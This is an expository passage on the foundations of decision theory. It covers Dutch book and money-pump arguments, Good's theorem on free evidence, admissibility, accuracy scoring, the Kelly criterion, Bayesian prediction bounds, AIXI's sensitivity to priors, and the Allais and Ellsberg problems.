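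*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) identifies this overreach as the reason Dutch book arguments over time are especially controversial. Philosophers have made several attempts to keep the argument for conditioning without the one for Reflection. Briggs (2008), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, distinguishes Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those that reveal only self-doubt, and puts the book against agents who don't condition in the first group. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, counts an agent as incoherent only if the bets would lose money under any interpretation of the claims involved, just as a set of sentences is logically inconsistent only if no interpretation makes them all true. By this test, the arguments for the laws of probability succeed and the one for Reflection fails, but the status of conditioning remains open.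 A sure loss over time is therefore not enough to show that an agent is irrational, and the case for conditioning depends on further premises.

### The money pump

Someone has cyclic preferences if she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. In those cases she prefers less sugar, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. She starts with a one-lump cup, and a trader makes her these offers.

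1. He offers three lumps in exchange for her one. She prefers three to one, so she accepts.
2. He offers two lumps in exchange for the three. She can't taste the difference and prefers less sugar, so she accepts.
3. He offers her original one-lump cup in exchange for the two-lump cup and one cent. She prefers one lump to two by enough to pay a cent, so she accepts.

She now has the cup she started with and one cent less, and the trader can begin again. Her strategy was dominated, meaning that some available alternative does better in at least one case and worse in none. Here, that alternative was to refuse every offer.

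This version, which dates from a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, works only on someone who considers each trade in isolation. If she doesn't know what trades are coming, the trader is exploiting her ignorance, which doesn't show that she is irrational. If she does know, she can reason backwards from the last trade. She would accept it, so accepting the second trade would leave her with the one-lump cup and a cent poorer. She prefers three lumps to that, so she will stop after the first trade, with three lumps and all her money.

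*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) changes the offers so that foresight no longer helps. The coffee drinker again starts with one lump and knows the whole series of offers in advance. The trader first asks whether she will pay a cent to keep her cup. If she refuses, he offers to swap it for a cup with two lumps, and if she refuses that, for one with three. The series ends as soon as she accepts an offer. She reasons from the bottom of this table upwards.

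| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a cent to keep one lump | One lump, minus a cent | Two lumps, since she would accept the next offer | Accept |
| Swap one lump for two | Two lumps | Three lumps, since she would accept the next offer | Accept |
| Swap one lump for three | Three lumps | One lump | Accept |

She pays a cent for a cup she could have kept for free. An earlier money pump by Rabinowicz also worked against agents who reason backwards, but only if they trusted their own future choices even after making an irrational one. The newer pump doesn't need that assumption, because every choice these agents reach by reasoning backwards ends the series of offers. If the coffee drinker would always pay one cent more for an option she prefers, a longer series can make her pay over a million dollars at the first step.

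She could still escape if she could resolve at the start to refuse all three offers and stick to this when the trader offers her three lumps. Gustafsson's argument rules this out by assuming that which choices are rational at any point depends only on what can still happen from there. Someone who thinks it can be rational to keep to an earlier plan will reject that assumption.

### What counts as a cycle

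An apparent cycle may also disappear when we describe the options more fully. Suppose a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He may think that staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. "At home" and "at home as a coward" are then different outcomes, and his preferences have no cycle. But if every difference in circumstances counted as a different outcome, no one's preferences would be cyclic, and the requirement to avoid cycles would rule nothing out. To avoid this, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The argument then depends on a judgement about what it is rational to care about, which the money pump itself can't supply.

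Transitivity also requires more than avoiding cycles of this sort. A coffee drinker who cares only about taste is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. Her preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle. We can create a cycle by adding small costs. She should prefer one free lump to two lumps for one cent, since they taste the same to her. For the same reason, she should prefer two lumps for one cent to three lumps for two cents. If she would pay more than two cents for the better taste, she prefers three lumps for two cents to one free lump, and the trader can exploit her. This reasoning assumes that a one-cent difference breaks any indifference. Someone might be unable to choose between free trips to Austin and Boston, and remain unable to choose if the Boston trip cost a dollar. Gustafsson replies that such insensitivity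 is a gap in the person's preferences rather than indifference. He tries to rule out such gaps with a separate, more disputed money pump for completeness.

### Refusing to bet and never meeting an exploiter

An agent can avoid a Dutch book by declining to bet. She can also add up the prices of the two bets, see that she would pay $1.10 for a certain $1, and refuse the pair. So an incoherent agent need not lose money, and an argument that assumed people always take fair bets would start from a false premise. Defenders usually reply that the argument is about how she values the bets, whether or not she takes them. If she judges each bet to be worth its price but rejects the pair, her valuations still conflict.

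That reply assumes that a pair of bets is worth the sum of their separate values, which is often untrue of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. She might accept either of two $2 bets on its own but sensibly refuse to take both, because if she lost both she would have to walk home. Keeping the stakes small or measuring the payoffs in utility reduces the problem. But measuring in utility assumes that utilities add up across bets, and someone who doubts that an agent should value gambles this way need not accept that.

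Most people will never meet a trader who knows their preferences and sets out to exploit them. Gustafsson answers that whether someone is rational should not depend on luck, so the possibility of an exploiter is enough. This defends a claim about rationality but gives little practical reason to correct a fault that rarely does any harm. A more practical answer is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can waste resources even if nobody exploits it. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* cites Steve Omohundro's example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will therefore spend a lot of time taking taxis between them.

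Reason and colleagues found a less obvious problem with incoherence, which arises even when no one is betting against the model. They studied models that choose which data to collect next. Several standard formulas estimate how informative new data will be, and these formulas are equivalent if the model is coherent. For every approximate model in the study, the formulas selected different data in a substantial share of decisions, and one of them selected worse data on average than another.

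### Sure loss as a sign of inconsistency

Many philosophers now think the loss is only a vivid illustration of a fault the agent already has. Ramsey seems to have meant this when he wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". The agent with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 values a certain dollar at $1.10 when it comes as two weather bets, and at $1 when it comes as a banknote. On this reading, she has the fault even if she never bets and there are no bookmakers.

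It is hard to show that the inconsistency lies in her beliefs. Brian Hedden points out that the argument assumes part of its conclusion when it takes 60 cents as her fair price for the bet on rain. That price is fair if she gives "no rain" a weight of 0.4, but her actual probability for it is 0.5. If she uses both of her actual probabilities, then at a price of x dollars she gains 1 − x with weight 0.6 and loses x with weight 0.5. These balance when x is 6/11, or about 55 cents. Similarly, her fair price for the bet on no rain is 5/11, or about 45 cents. The two prices add up to $1, so the Dutch book no longer works. Her probabilities still break the laws of probability, but to show a fault in them, the argument needs a further premise about how she should use her beliefs to value bets.

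Some violations also don't involve valuing the same thing in two ways. In their strongest form, the laws of probability give every necessary truth a probability of 1. Someone who hasn't heard of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem may give the theorem a probability of 0.9. She would be certain to lose money if she sold a $1 bet on it for 90 cents, yet her doubt is reasonable given what she knows. The Stanford entry concludes that the Dutch book argument, under idealising assumptions about how beliefs guide valuations, shows that incoherence is a defect in how an agent evaluates her options. An agent with that defect can still be managing her opinions as well as her time and evidence allow.

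### Consistency, accuracy and values

None of these arguments gives a reason to prefer one consistent set of beliefs over another. The agent who started with 0.6 and 0.5 can escape the bookmaker by moving to 0.6 and 0.4, to 0.5 and 0.5, or to any other pair of probabilities that adds up to 1. Someone who gives a 99% chance that the sun will not rise tomorrow and a 1% chance that it will is also safe from a Dutch book. Conditioning does not protect her from error either, because her later beliefs depend on the probabilities she started with.

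The same is true of preferences. Arbital points out that there are six ways to rank three pizza toppings without ties, and that any of them would keep a person from paying for a series of trades that ends where it began. An agent that always ranks cruelty above kindness is no easier to exploit in this way than one with the opposite ranking.

Incoherent beliefs can also be more accurate than coherent ones. If it rains on 55% of days like tomorrow, incoherent probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain are closer to the actual frequencies than coherent probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Reason and colleagues found that when incoherence led a model's formulas to select different data, the harm from the disagreement depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were.

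## What a Bayesian agent is guaranteed about its results

Mathematicians have proved several guarantees for an agent that conditions on its evidence and maximises expected utility, although coherent beliefs can still be badly wrong. Some of these guarantees hold only on average, with the average taken using the agent's own prior probabilities. Others hold whatever the world is like, but rule out less than one might expect.

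### The best policy by the agent's own prior

A policy assigns an act to each possible observation. An agent that conditions on what it observes and then maximises expected utility follows the best policy by its own prior. It picks the best act for each observation separately, so no other policy can have a higher expected utility averaged over all the observations.

This guarantee is relative to the agent's prior, so if the prior is wrong, a policy that is optimal by that prior can do worse than another. Suppose the doctor in the clinic example can use the test only once. If her prior probability of disease is 1%, her best policy is never to treat, which has an expected utility of 99.0, compared with 98.8 for treating the patients who test positive. But if 10% of her patients actually have the disease, never treating averages 90.0 per patient, while treating those who test positive would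 average 96.4.

### Free evidence

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility, and raises it if some possible result would give the agent reason to choose differently. He was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse may have one probability of winning given who its jockey is, and another given everything we know about the race. Ayer asked why we should bet by the second if each is correct relative to its evidence. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces earlier versions of Good's answer to an unpublished note by Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

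The proof is short. An agent that has seen the evidence can still do what it would have done without it, with the same expected utility as before. It does something else only if that has a higher expected utility given the evidence. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the agent to a government that picks the best tax system for each state, so that total income can't be lower than under the best single system for the whole country.

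*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) also shows the result in general form on a graph. In the doctor's case, the graph plots her highest available expected utility against the probability of disease. Each act gives a straight line, and the graph follows whichever line is higher, so it bends upwards where they cross. Evidence can raise or lower her probability, but the average of her possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, equals her current one. After one positive test, a second has a 16% chance of raising her probability from 9% to 50% and an 84% chance of lowering it to 1%. Her expected utility would then be 85.0 or 98.9, which gives the earlier average of 96.6, compared with 90.8 for deciding at once. Because the graph bends only upwards, the average expected utility after seeing the evidence is never lower than the expected utility of deciding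 at once.

The agent gains only in expectation, since a test can mislead. The gain also depends on several conditions, which *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) reviews. Getting the evidence must take no money, time or other resources, and the agent's acts must not change the probabilities of the states. The agent must also expect to update and choose consistently later. Other people's reactions can also undo the gain. For example, someone who takes a free genetic test may be worse off if insurers then raise her premiums.

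The guarantee also requires the agent to have a single probability for each state. Some agents instead use a set of probabilities and choose the act whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that free information can make such an agent worse off by its own standard if it has to act on what it learns. If it can adopt a policy of ignoring the result, the value of the information can't be negative.

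Ahmed and Salow give a stranger counterexample, in which the agent can't tell exactly what she has learned. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, and she can judge its position only to within one place. If it points to 53, she learns only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so she finds "even" more likely when the truth is "odd", and vice versa. Suppose she can pay 60 cents for a bet on either one that pays $1 if it wins. If she looks first, she is sure to buy the losing bet, so she would do better not to look. The example assumes that she can't work out the hand's position from the fact that she received this evidence, and some philosophers reject that assumption.

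London and Mohseni extend Good's theorem from learning facts to reflecting on values. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange, and each thinks only of dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection, the arborist realises that she wants the seeds and the baker that he wants the rind, so one way of dividing it is better for both than they had thought. London and Mohseni prove that an agent who might discover such distinctions among her options gains on average by pausing to look for them. Their main assumption is that she now values each option at the average of the values she might give it after reflection, so the guarantee doesn't cover someone who expects reflection to corrupt her values.

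### Undominated decision rules

The statistician Abraham Wald looked for a guarantee that doesn't assume a prior. He compared decision rules by how well they do on average in each state separately. With one test, the doctor has four rules that involve no randomness.

| Rule | Average utility if ill | Average utility if healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Always treat | 80 | 90 |
| Never treat | 0 | 100 |
| Treat if the test is positive | 72 | 99.1 |
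| Treat if the test is negative | 8 | 90.9 |

Treating only those who test negative is dominated, because treating only those who test positive is better for both ill and healthy patients. None of the other three rules dominates another, and each is best for some prior. Never treating is best if the prior probability of disease is below 1.2%, always treating is best if it is above 53%, and treating only those who test positive is best in between. Tossing a coin to decide between always treating and never treating is also dominated, because it averages 40 for ill patients and 95 for healthy ones, while following the test gives 72 and 99.1.

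This pattern holds whenever the number of states is finite. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) explains that every undominated rule is then optimal for some prior, and any rule optimal for a prior that gives every state a positive probability is undominated. A graph shows why. Each rule is a point, with its average for ill patients on one axis and its average for healthy patients on the other. Choosing between rules at random fills in the area between the points, and the undominated rules lie on the upper right edge of that area. At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the area without cutting into it, and the slope of the line gives a prior for which the rule at that point is best.

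With infinitely many states, the result needs further conditions. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved that under certain conditions, for any rule that isn't optimal for any prior, some rule that is optimal for a prior does at least as well in every state. Results of this kind, called complete class theorems, don't cover some familiar problems. Suppose we want to estimate an unknown quantity from one measurement with a normally distributed error of variance 1, and the penalty is the square of our mistake. The obvious estimate is the measurement itself. No rule dominates it, but it isn't optimal for any prior. It is only a limit of optimal rules. If the prior is normal with mean zero and variance K, the best estimate is K/(K + 1) times the measurement, which approaches the measurement as K grows.

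Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that even such limits can be dominated. If we estimate three or more unrelated quantities at once and judge the estimates by the sum of their squared errors, the rule of using each measurement as it stands is dominated. Duanmu and Roy restore a close connection between undominated and Bayesian rules by allowing priors with infinitely small probabilities, and *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) gives an exact equivalence along these lines.

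The theorem is a good reason to avoid rules that don't fit any prior, but it doesn't help anyone choose among the rest. If one patient in a thousand has a disease, a doctor who treats everybody for it is following an undominated rule, even if the doctor adopted the rule by habit and has never thought about probabilities.

### Accuracy

Beliefs can also be dominated if we score them for accuracy. The Brier score takes the difference between each probability and the truth (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), squares it, and adds up the squares. Lower scores are better. An agent who assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain scores worse than one who assigns 0.55 and 0.45, whether or not it rains.

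| Forecast for rain and no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.610 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

Bruno de Finetti proved that for every incoherent forecast of a finite list of events, there is a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth however the events turn out, and that no coherent forecast has such an alternative. On a graph, the coherent forecasts for rain and no rain lie on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), whose ends represent the two possible outcomes. A perpendicular from the incoherent forecast (0.6, 0.5) meets this line at (0.55, 0.45), which by Pythagoras's theorem is closer to both ends than (0.6, 0.5) is.

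Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended the theorem to every continuous proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting her actual probability. If hers is 0.6, she expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. The absolute difference between forecast and truth is not a proper score, because she would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and only 0.47 for 0.65. It also wouldn't support the argument, because both forecasts in the table would score 0.9 if it rains and 1.1 if it doesn't, and no coherent forecast would do better in both cases.

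This argument involves no bets, unlike a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes such arguments as applying decision theory's norms to beliefs, with accuracy or another purely epistemic value replacing practical utility. A similar argument supports conditioning. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed in 2006 that an agent who plans to condition expects, by her present probabilities, to be at least as accurate as under any other plan.

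It is less clear what the incoherent agent should do. Suppose she knows that the chance of rain is exactly 60%, and her only mistake is assigning 0.5 to no rain. The coherent forecast that fits her evidence is 0.6 and 0.4, but if it stays dry, this scores 0.72, which is worse than her present 0.61. The forecast that is sure to beat hers puts rain at 0.55, which she knows is wrong. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson have raised a similar worry. Defenders can reply that the theorem shows only that her present beliefs are defective, and that she needs the evidence to choose a replacement.

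### The long run and the size of a stake

A traditional argument for maximising expected utility is that it gives better results in the long run. If an agent faces the same gamble many times and the trials are independent, the laws of large numbers imply that its average gain will very probably be close to the expected value. A doctor with thousands of similar patients can therefore expect the best average result by choosing the treatment with the highest expected utility.

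The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises several objections to the long-run argument. People choose a career or a spouse only a few times, so it is unclear why the results of endless repetition should matter. Trials may also not be independent. For example, if one course of antibiotics fails, resistant bacteria may make the next more likely to fail. The laws of large numbers make a good average very probable but not certain. They also concern sums of separate gains, whereas a gambler who reinvests her winnings multiplies them.

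Suppose she starts with $100 and can repeatedly bet any share of her money, with a 60% chance of doubling her stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Each dollar she bets returns $1.20 on average, so she maximises her expected money by betting everything every time. After 20 rounds the expected amount is $3,834, but she has nothing left unless she wins all 20, which has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004. The average is high because she would then have over $100 million.

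John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 which stake makes money grow fastest. If she bets a share f of her money each round, the long-run growth rate is

0.6 · ln(1 + f) + 0.4 · ln(1 − f),

which is highest when f is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20%.

| Share bet each round | Mean after 20 rounds | Median after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $219 | $150 |
| 40% | $466 | $95 |
| 100% | $3,834 | $0 |

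At 40%, her expected money rises by 8% a round, yet in the long run she will almost certainly lose nearly all of it.

The expected utility rule leads to betting everything, and so to ruin, only if utility is proportional to money. If utility is the logarithm of money, so that each doubling is worth the same, maximising expected utility means betting exactly 20%, even in a single round. Losing everything would then be infinitely bad. A gambler who follows the Kelly rule and bets 20% will almost certainly end up richer than one who always bets any other fixed share, if they play for long enough. This long-run result doesn't settle which of these utilities a person should have, because someone who values the millionth dollar as much as the first has a reason to take the tiny chance of a fortune.

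### Predicting almost as well as the best hypothesis

A stronger guarantee applies to an agent that only makes predictions. Suppose it has a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations. The agent's own probability for a sequence is the average of theirs, weighted by the prior. We can measure its performance by log loss, which is log(1/q) when the agent gave probability q to what happened. In base 2, the loss is one bit for an event the agent considered 50% likely and two bits for one it considered 25% likely.

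If a hypothesis has prior weight w and gives the observed sequence probability P, the agent gives that sequence a probability of at least w · P, because the other terms in its weighted average are zero or more. The agent's total log loss therefore exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most ln(1/w), or log₂(1/w) in bits. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, the limit is 10 bits. This limit applies to the whole sequence, so over 10,000 predictions the agent loses on average at most a thousandth of a bit more per prediction than if it had used the best hypothesis from the start.

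The bound holds for every sequence. If a hypothesis has a prior of one in a million, the agent's total log loss exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most 20 bits. A poor prior therefore does limited harm to prediction as long as it gives the truth some weight, but there is no such limit if it gives the truth none.

### When no hypothesis is true

Statisticians call an agent's model misspecified when none of the hypotheses it considers is true. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 80% of the time and that it lands tails 80% of the time, and gives each a prior of 1/2. Before any tosses, the agent's probability of heads is 50%, which is correct.

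Each head multiplies the odds for the first hypothesis by four, and each tail divides them by four. If 100 tosses give 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. The agent now puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 80%, so it would pay up to 80 cents for a bet that pays $1 on heads and is worth only 50 cents. More evidence has made the agent worse off, even though it was right, given its prior, to expect the evidence to help.

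The bound on log loss still holds, but it only compares the agent with two poor hypotheses. The agent loses about 123 bits over these tosses, at most one bit more than the better of the two, while a forecaster who said 50% every time would lose 100. Further tosses won't correct the mistake. The agent will spend most of its time nearly certain of one hypothesis or the other, and will occasionally swing between them. In general, Robert Berk showed in 1966 that posteriors tend to concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth, even if none is close.

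Giving the fair-coin hypothesis a prior of just 1% would have prevented this. After the same 100 tosses, the agent would have been almost certain that the coin was fair. This is a good reason to consider many hypotheses, including unlikely ones.

### AIXI

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended this idea with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate. At each step AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It chooses the act with the highest expected total reward, discounting later rewards. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long has a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so simpler environments get more weight. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but Hutter proposed it as a standard for what intelligence could achieve.

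If the world is computable, AIXI is not misspecified, and its extra log loss is at most K bits. Program length depends on the programming language, but this matters little for prediction, because adding a translator of fixed length converts any program from one general-purpose language to another. Changing the language therefore changes the bound by at most a constant.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that nothing similar holds for AIXI's actions. For any computable policy, however poor, they construct a "dogmatic" prior. It puts about 99% of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. The other 1% goes to the ordinary mixture of environments. Departing from the policy therefore has an expected reward of less than 0.01 per step, even if it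 would bring the maximum reward in every ordinary environment. AIXI will follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

It will also never discover its mistake, because the two parts of the prior predict the same observations until the agent departs from the policy. For example, if AIXI earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only one bit in three right, while random guessing would get half. Yet this prior predicts nearly as well as the ordinary one. Every environment keeps about 1% of its usual weight, so the extra log loss is at most 7 bits.

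Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a prior is unnatural, but they report that attempts to define a natural programming language have failed, and that requiring a language to be close to a standard one still leaves the problem of choosing the standard. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a different prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

It is also little comfort that no policy dominates AIXI, because Leike and Hutter proved that no policy dominates any other in the class of all computable environments. Given two policies that act differently at some point, there is an environment that leads to that point and then gives the first policy the maximum reward forever and the second nothing. Looking for dominated policies therefore excludes none here, whereas it excluded one rule in four in the clinic, with its two states. AIXI does have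 the highest average reward across environments, but only if we weight them by its own prior. With a suitable prior, even doing nothing comes arbitrarily close to the highest possible average.

### Predicting well and acting well

An agent can predict the results of its own policy perfectly and still act badly, because it observes only the consequences of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's estimate of its own future reward converges to the truth, but its estimates for policies it doesn't follow may never converge.

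A simpler agent can have the same problem. Suppose it will make 100 plays on two slot machines. The first always pays 50 cents. The second pays either 90 cents every time or nothing every time, and one play will show which. If the agent thinks there is a 2% chance that the second machine pays 90 cents, trying it first has an expected total of $50.31, so the agent tries it. At 1% the expected total is $49.91, so the agent stays with the first machine and takes a certain $50. If the second machine does pay 90 cents, the agent gets $50 instead of $90, yet it never makes a wrong prediction about what it will be paid. Good's theorem doesn't help, because the agent has to give up a certain 50 cents to get the evidence.

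The usual remedy is to explore more than an expected utility maximizer would. With Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its posterior probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Given enough plays, it would try the second machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that researchers once conjectured that AIXI would learn to act optimally in any computable environment, but that this is false because a bad prior can prevent it. The paper also notes that adding Thompson sampling can reduce the problem.

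Exploration is risky when mistakes are permanent. In one environment, turning left at the start might lead to zero reward forever, and in another, turning right might. No agent can do well in both without knowing beforehand which it is in. In his overview *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter accepts that no agent of this kind can learn to act optimally in every environment. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible from its current situation in any computable environment. To achieve this, it has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be disastrous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, since no action available there would do better.

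The problem is much smaller where an agent can recover from any mistake. Leike and Hutter report that in a class of such environments, a Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead comes to act optimally. The problem disappears when the agent sees the right answer whatever it does and cares only about the next reward, as a weather forecaster might. An agent that can make irreversible mistakes has no comparable guarantee, and must rely on its prior to judge which experiments are too dangerous to try.

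## Disputed axioms about risk, unknown odds and incomparable options

Hardly anyone defends cyclic preferences, but many philosophers and economists defend preferences that violate independence, the sure-thing principle or completeness. They point to choices that seem reasonable but that no expected utility maximiser could make. Some agents who choose this way will accept deals that leave them worse off. Others can avoid such losses, so defending the axiom in their case requires a different argument.

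### The Allais problem

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two pairs of gambles. They can be presented as a lottery in which the agent draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

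Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because they would rather have a sure million than risk getting nothing. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because either will probably pay nothing and gamble 4 has a much bigger prize. For an expected utility maximiser, the first preference means that

u($1M) > 0.01 · u($0) + 0.10 · u($5M) + 0.89 · u($1M).

Subtracting 0.89 · u($1M) from both sides gives

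0.11 · u($1M) > 0.01 · u($0) + 0.10 · u($5M).

The second preference means that 0.90 · u($0) + 0.10 · u($5M) is greater than 0.11 · u($1M) + 0.89 · u($0). Subtracting 0.89 · u($0) from both sides gives the reverse of the earlier inequality, so no utilities can satisfy both. Within each pair, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever gamble the agent takes, so independence implies that they should not affect the choice.

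One response is to describe the outcomes more fully. Someone who draws ticket 1 in gamble 2 has given up a sure million, and may feel regret that she would not feel in gamble 4. If "$0 with regret" counts as a different outcome from plain $0, the contradiction disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the worry that this makes the axioms trivial. The same worry arose for the man who thought it cowardly to stay at home.

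### Risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak defends the common choices as they stand. Expected utility theory explains caution about money by saying that each extra dollar is worth less than the last, but people can also be cautious because they want to be sure of getting something. Two people might each prefer one cup of coffee to a coin toss between two cups and none, one because she can't tolerate a second cup, and the other because he cares more about being sure of one, even though he would enjoy the second as much as the first. Expected utility theory has to give both of them a utility function in which the second cup adds less than the first.

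Buchak's rule adds a function r, which sets how much an agent cares about benefits that she gets in only some of the states. For a gamble with three outcomes, ordered from the worst, x₁, to the best, x₃, the risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + p₃) · (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + r(p₃) · (u(x₃) − u(x₂)).

The rule counts the worst outcome in full, because the agent is certain to do at least that well. It then weights each further improvement by r(p), where p is the probability of getting that improvement. If r(p) = p, the rule is the same as expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², which gives a 10% chance a weight of only 1% but a 99% chance a weight of about 98%.

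Suppose the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.990 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

The risk-weighted rule gives the common choices, and expected utility favours gamble 2. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) extends the rule to infinite weights, so it can also cover an agent who wants above all to make the worst outcome as good as possible.

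The rule's ranking of the gambles depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose that, whatever the prize, later events in her life are equally likely to add 1 to her utility or take 1 away. Gamble 1 then has a risk-weighted value of 0.50 and gamble 2 has 0.54, so the same cautious agent now prefers gamble 2. Gamble 1 no longer guarantees an outcome, and gamble 2's extra 1% risk of missing the prize matters less. The expected utilities do not change. Buchak's theory therefore supports the Allais choices only with further assumptions about how the agent regards the rest of her life.

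### A money pump for independence, and keeping to a plan

*Money-Pump Arguments* contains a money pump against anyone with the Allais preferences. Suppose someone with these preferences would pay two cents to swap gamble 3 for gamble 4, or gamble 2 for gamble 1. She owns a ticket that gives her gamble 3 if a fair coin lands heads and gamble 2 if tails. A trader tells her in advance what he will do.

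1. Before the toss, he asks her for one cent to go away and leave her with her ticket.
2. If she refuses, he tosses the coin. If it lands heads, he offers her gamble 4 for gamble 3 and two cents. If it lands tails, he offers her gamble 1 for gamble 2 and two cents.

She knows that she would accept the second offer either way, so refusing to pay at the start would leave her with an even chance of gamble 4 or gamble 1, less two cents. That gives her a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, the same chances as her original ticket. She therefore pays one cent at the start to avoid losing two. If she had refused every offer, she would have been a cent richer however the coin and the lottery turned out.

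The last step assumes that she prefers losing one cent to losing two when the chances of the prizes are the same. Gustafsson points out that Buchak accepts a stronger principle, so Buchak can't reject that step to defend the Allais choices.

The agent could instead decide at the start to refuse every offer and stick to that decision after the toss. The philosopher Edward McClennen calls this resolute choice. It avoids the loss, but if the coin lands heads, she must keep gamble 3 even though she would rather pay two cents to swap it for gamble 4.

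Gustafsson argues that no account of how she does this is satisfactory. If she still prefers to swap, she acts against a preference that already reflects everything she cares about. If adopting the plan changes her preferences, she avoids the problem only by giving up the preferences in dispute. If the plan makes her unable to swap, she has a way of binding herself that the original problem did not include. She might simply care about keeping to her plans, but it is hard to see why she should once the reasons for a plan no longer apply. A defender can reply that the plan leaves her better off than having no plan. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but that after the toss she faces a different choice and prefers to swap.

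Like his pump against the coffee drinker, this argument depends on the assumption that only what can still happen should affect a choice. Once the coin has landed heads, what she would have received on tails is irrelevant. This assumption is close to independence, under which tickets 12–100 are irrelevant when they pay the same either way, so someone who rejects independence may well reject it too. An agent that decides afresh at every step therefore needs independence to avoid loss. For an agent that can keep to a plan, the case for the axiom rests on the intuition that an outcome's value should not depend on what would have happened otherwise.

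### The Ellsberg problem

The Allais gambles have known probabilities, but in 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a problem in which some probabilities are unknown. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and the agent can win $100 by betting correctly on its colour.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning | Lowest chance |
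|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most people appear to prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. If they maximise expected utility and would rather have $100 than nothing, the first preference implies that p(red) is greater than p(black). The second implies that p(black) + p(yellow) is greater than p(red) + p(yellow), so p(black) is greater than p(red). This contradiction doesn't depend on how much the agent values money. Buchak's rule doesn't remove it, because her agent still has one probability for each colour and never prefers a smaller chance of the same prize. The choices violate the sure-thing principle, since the two pairs differ only in what happens if the ball is yellow.

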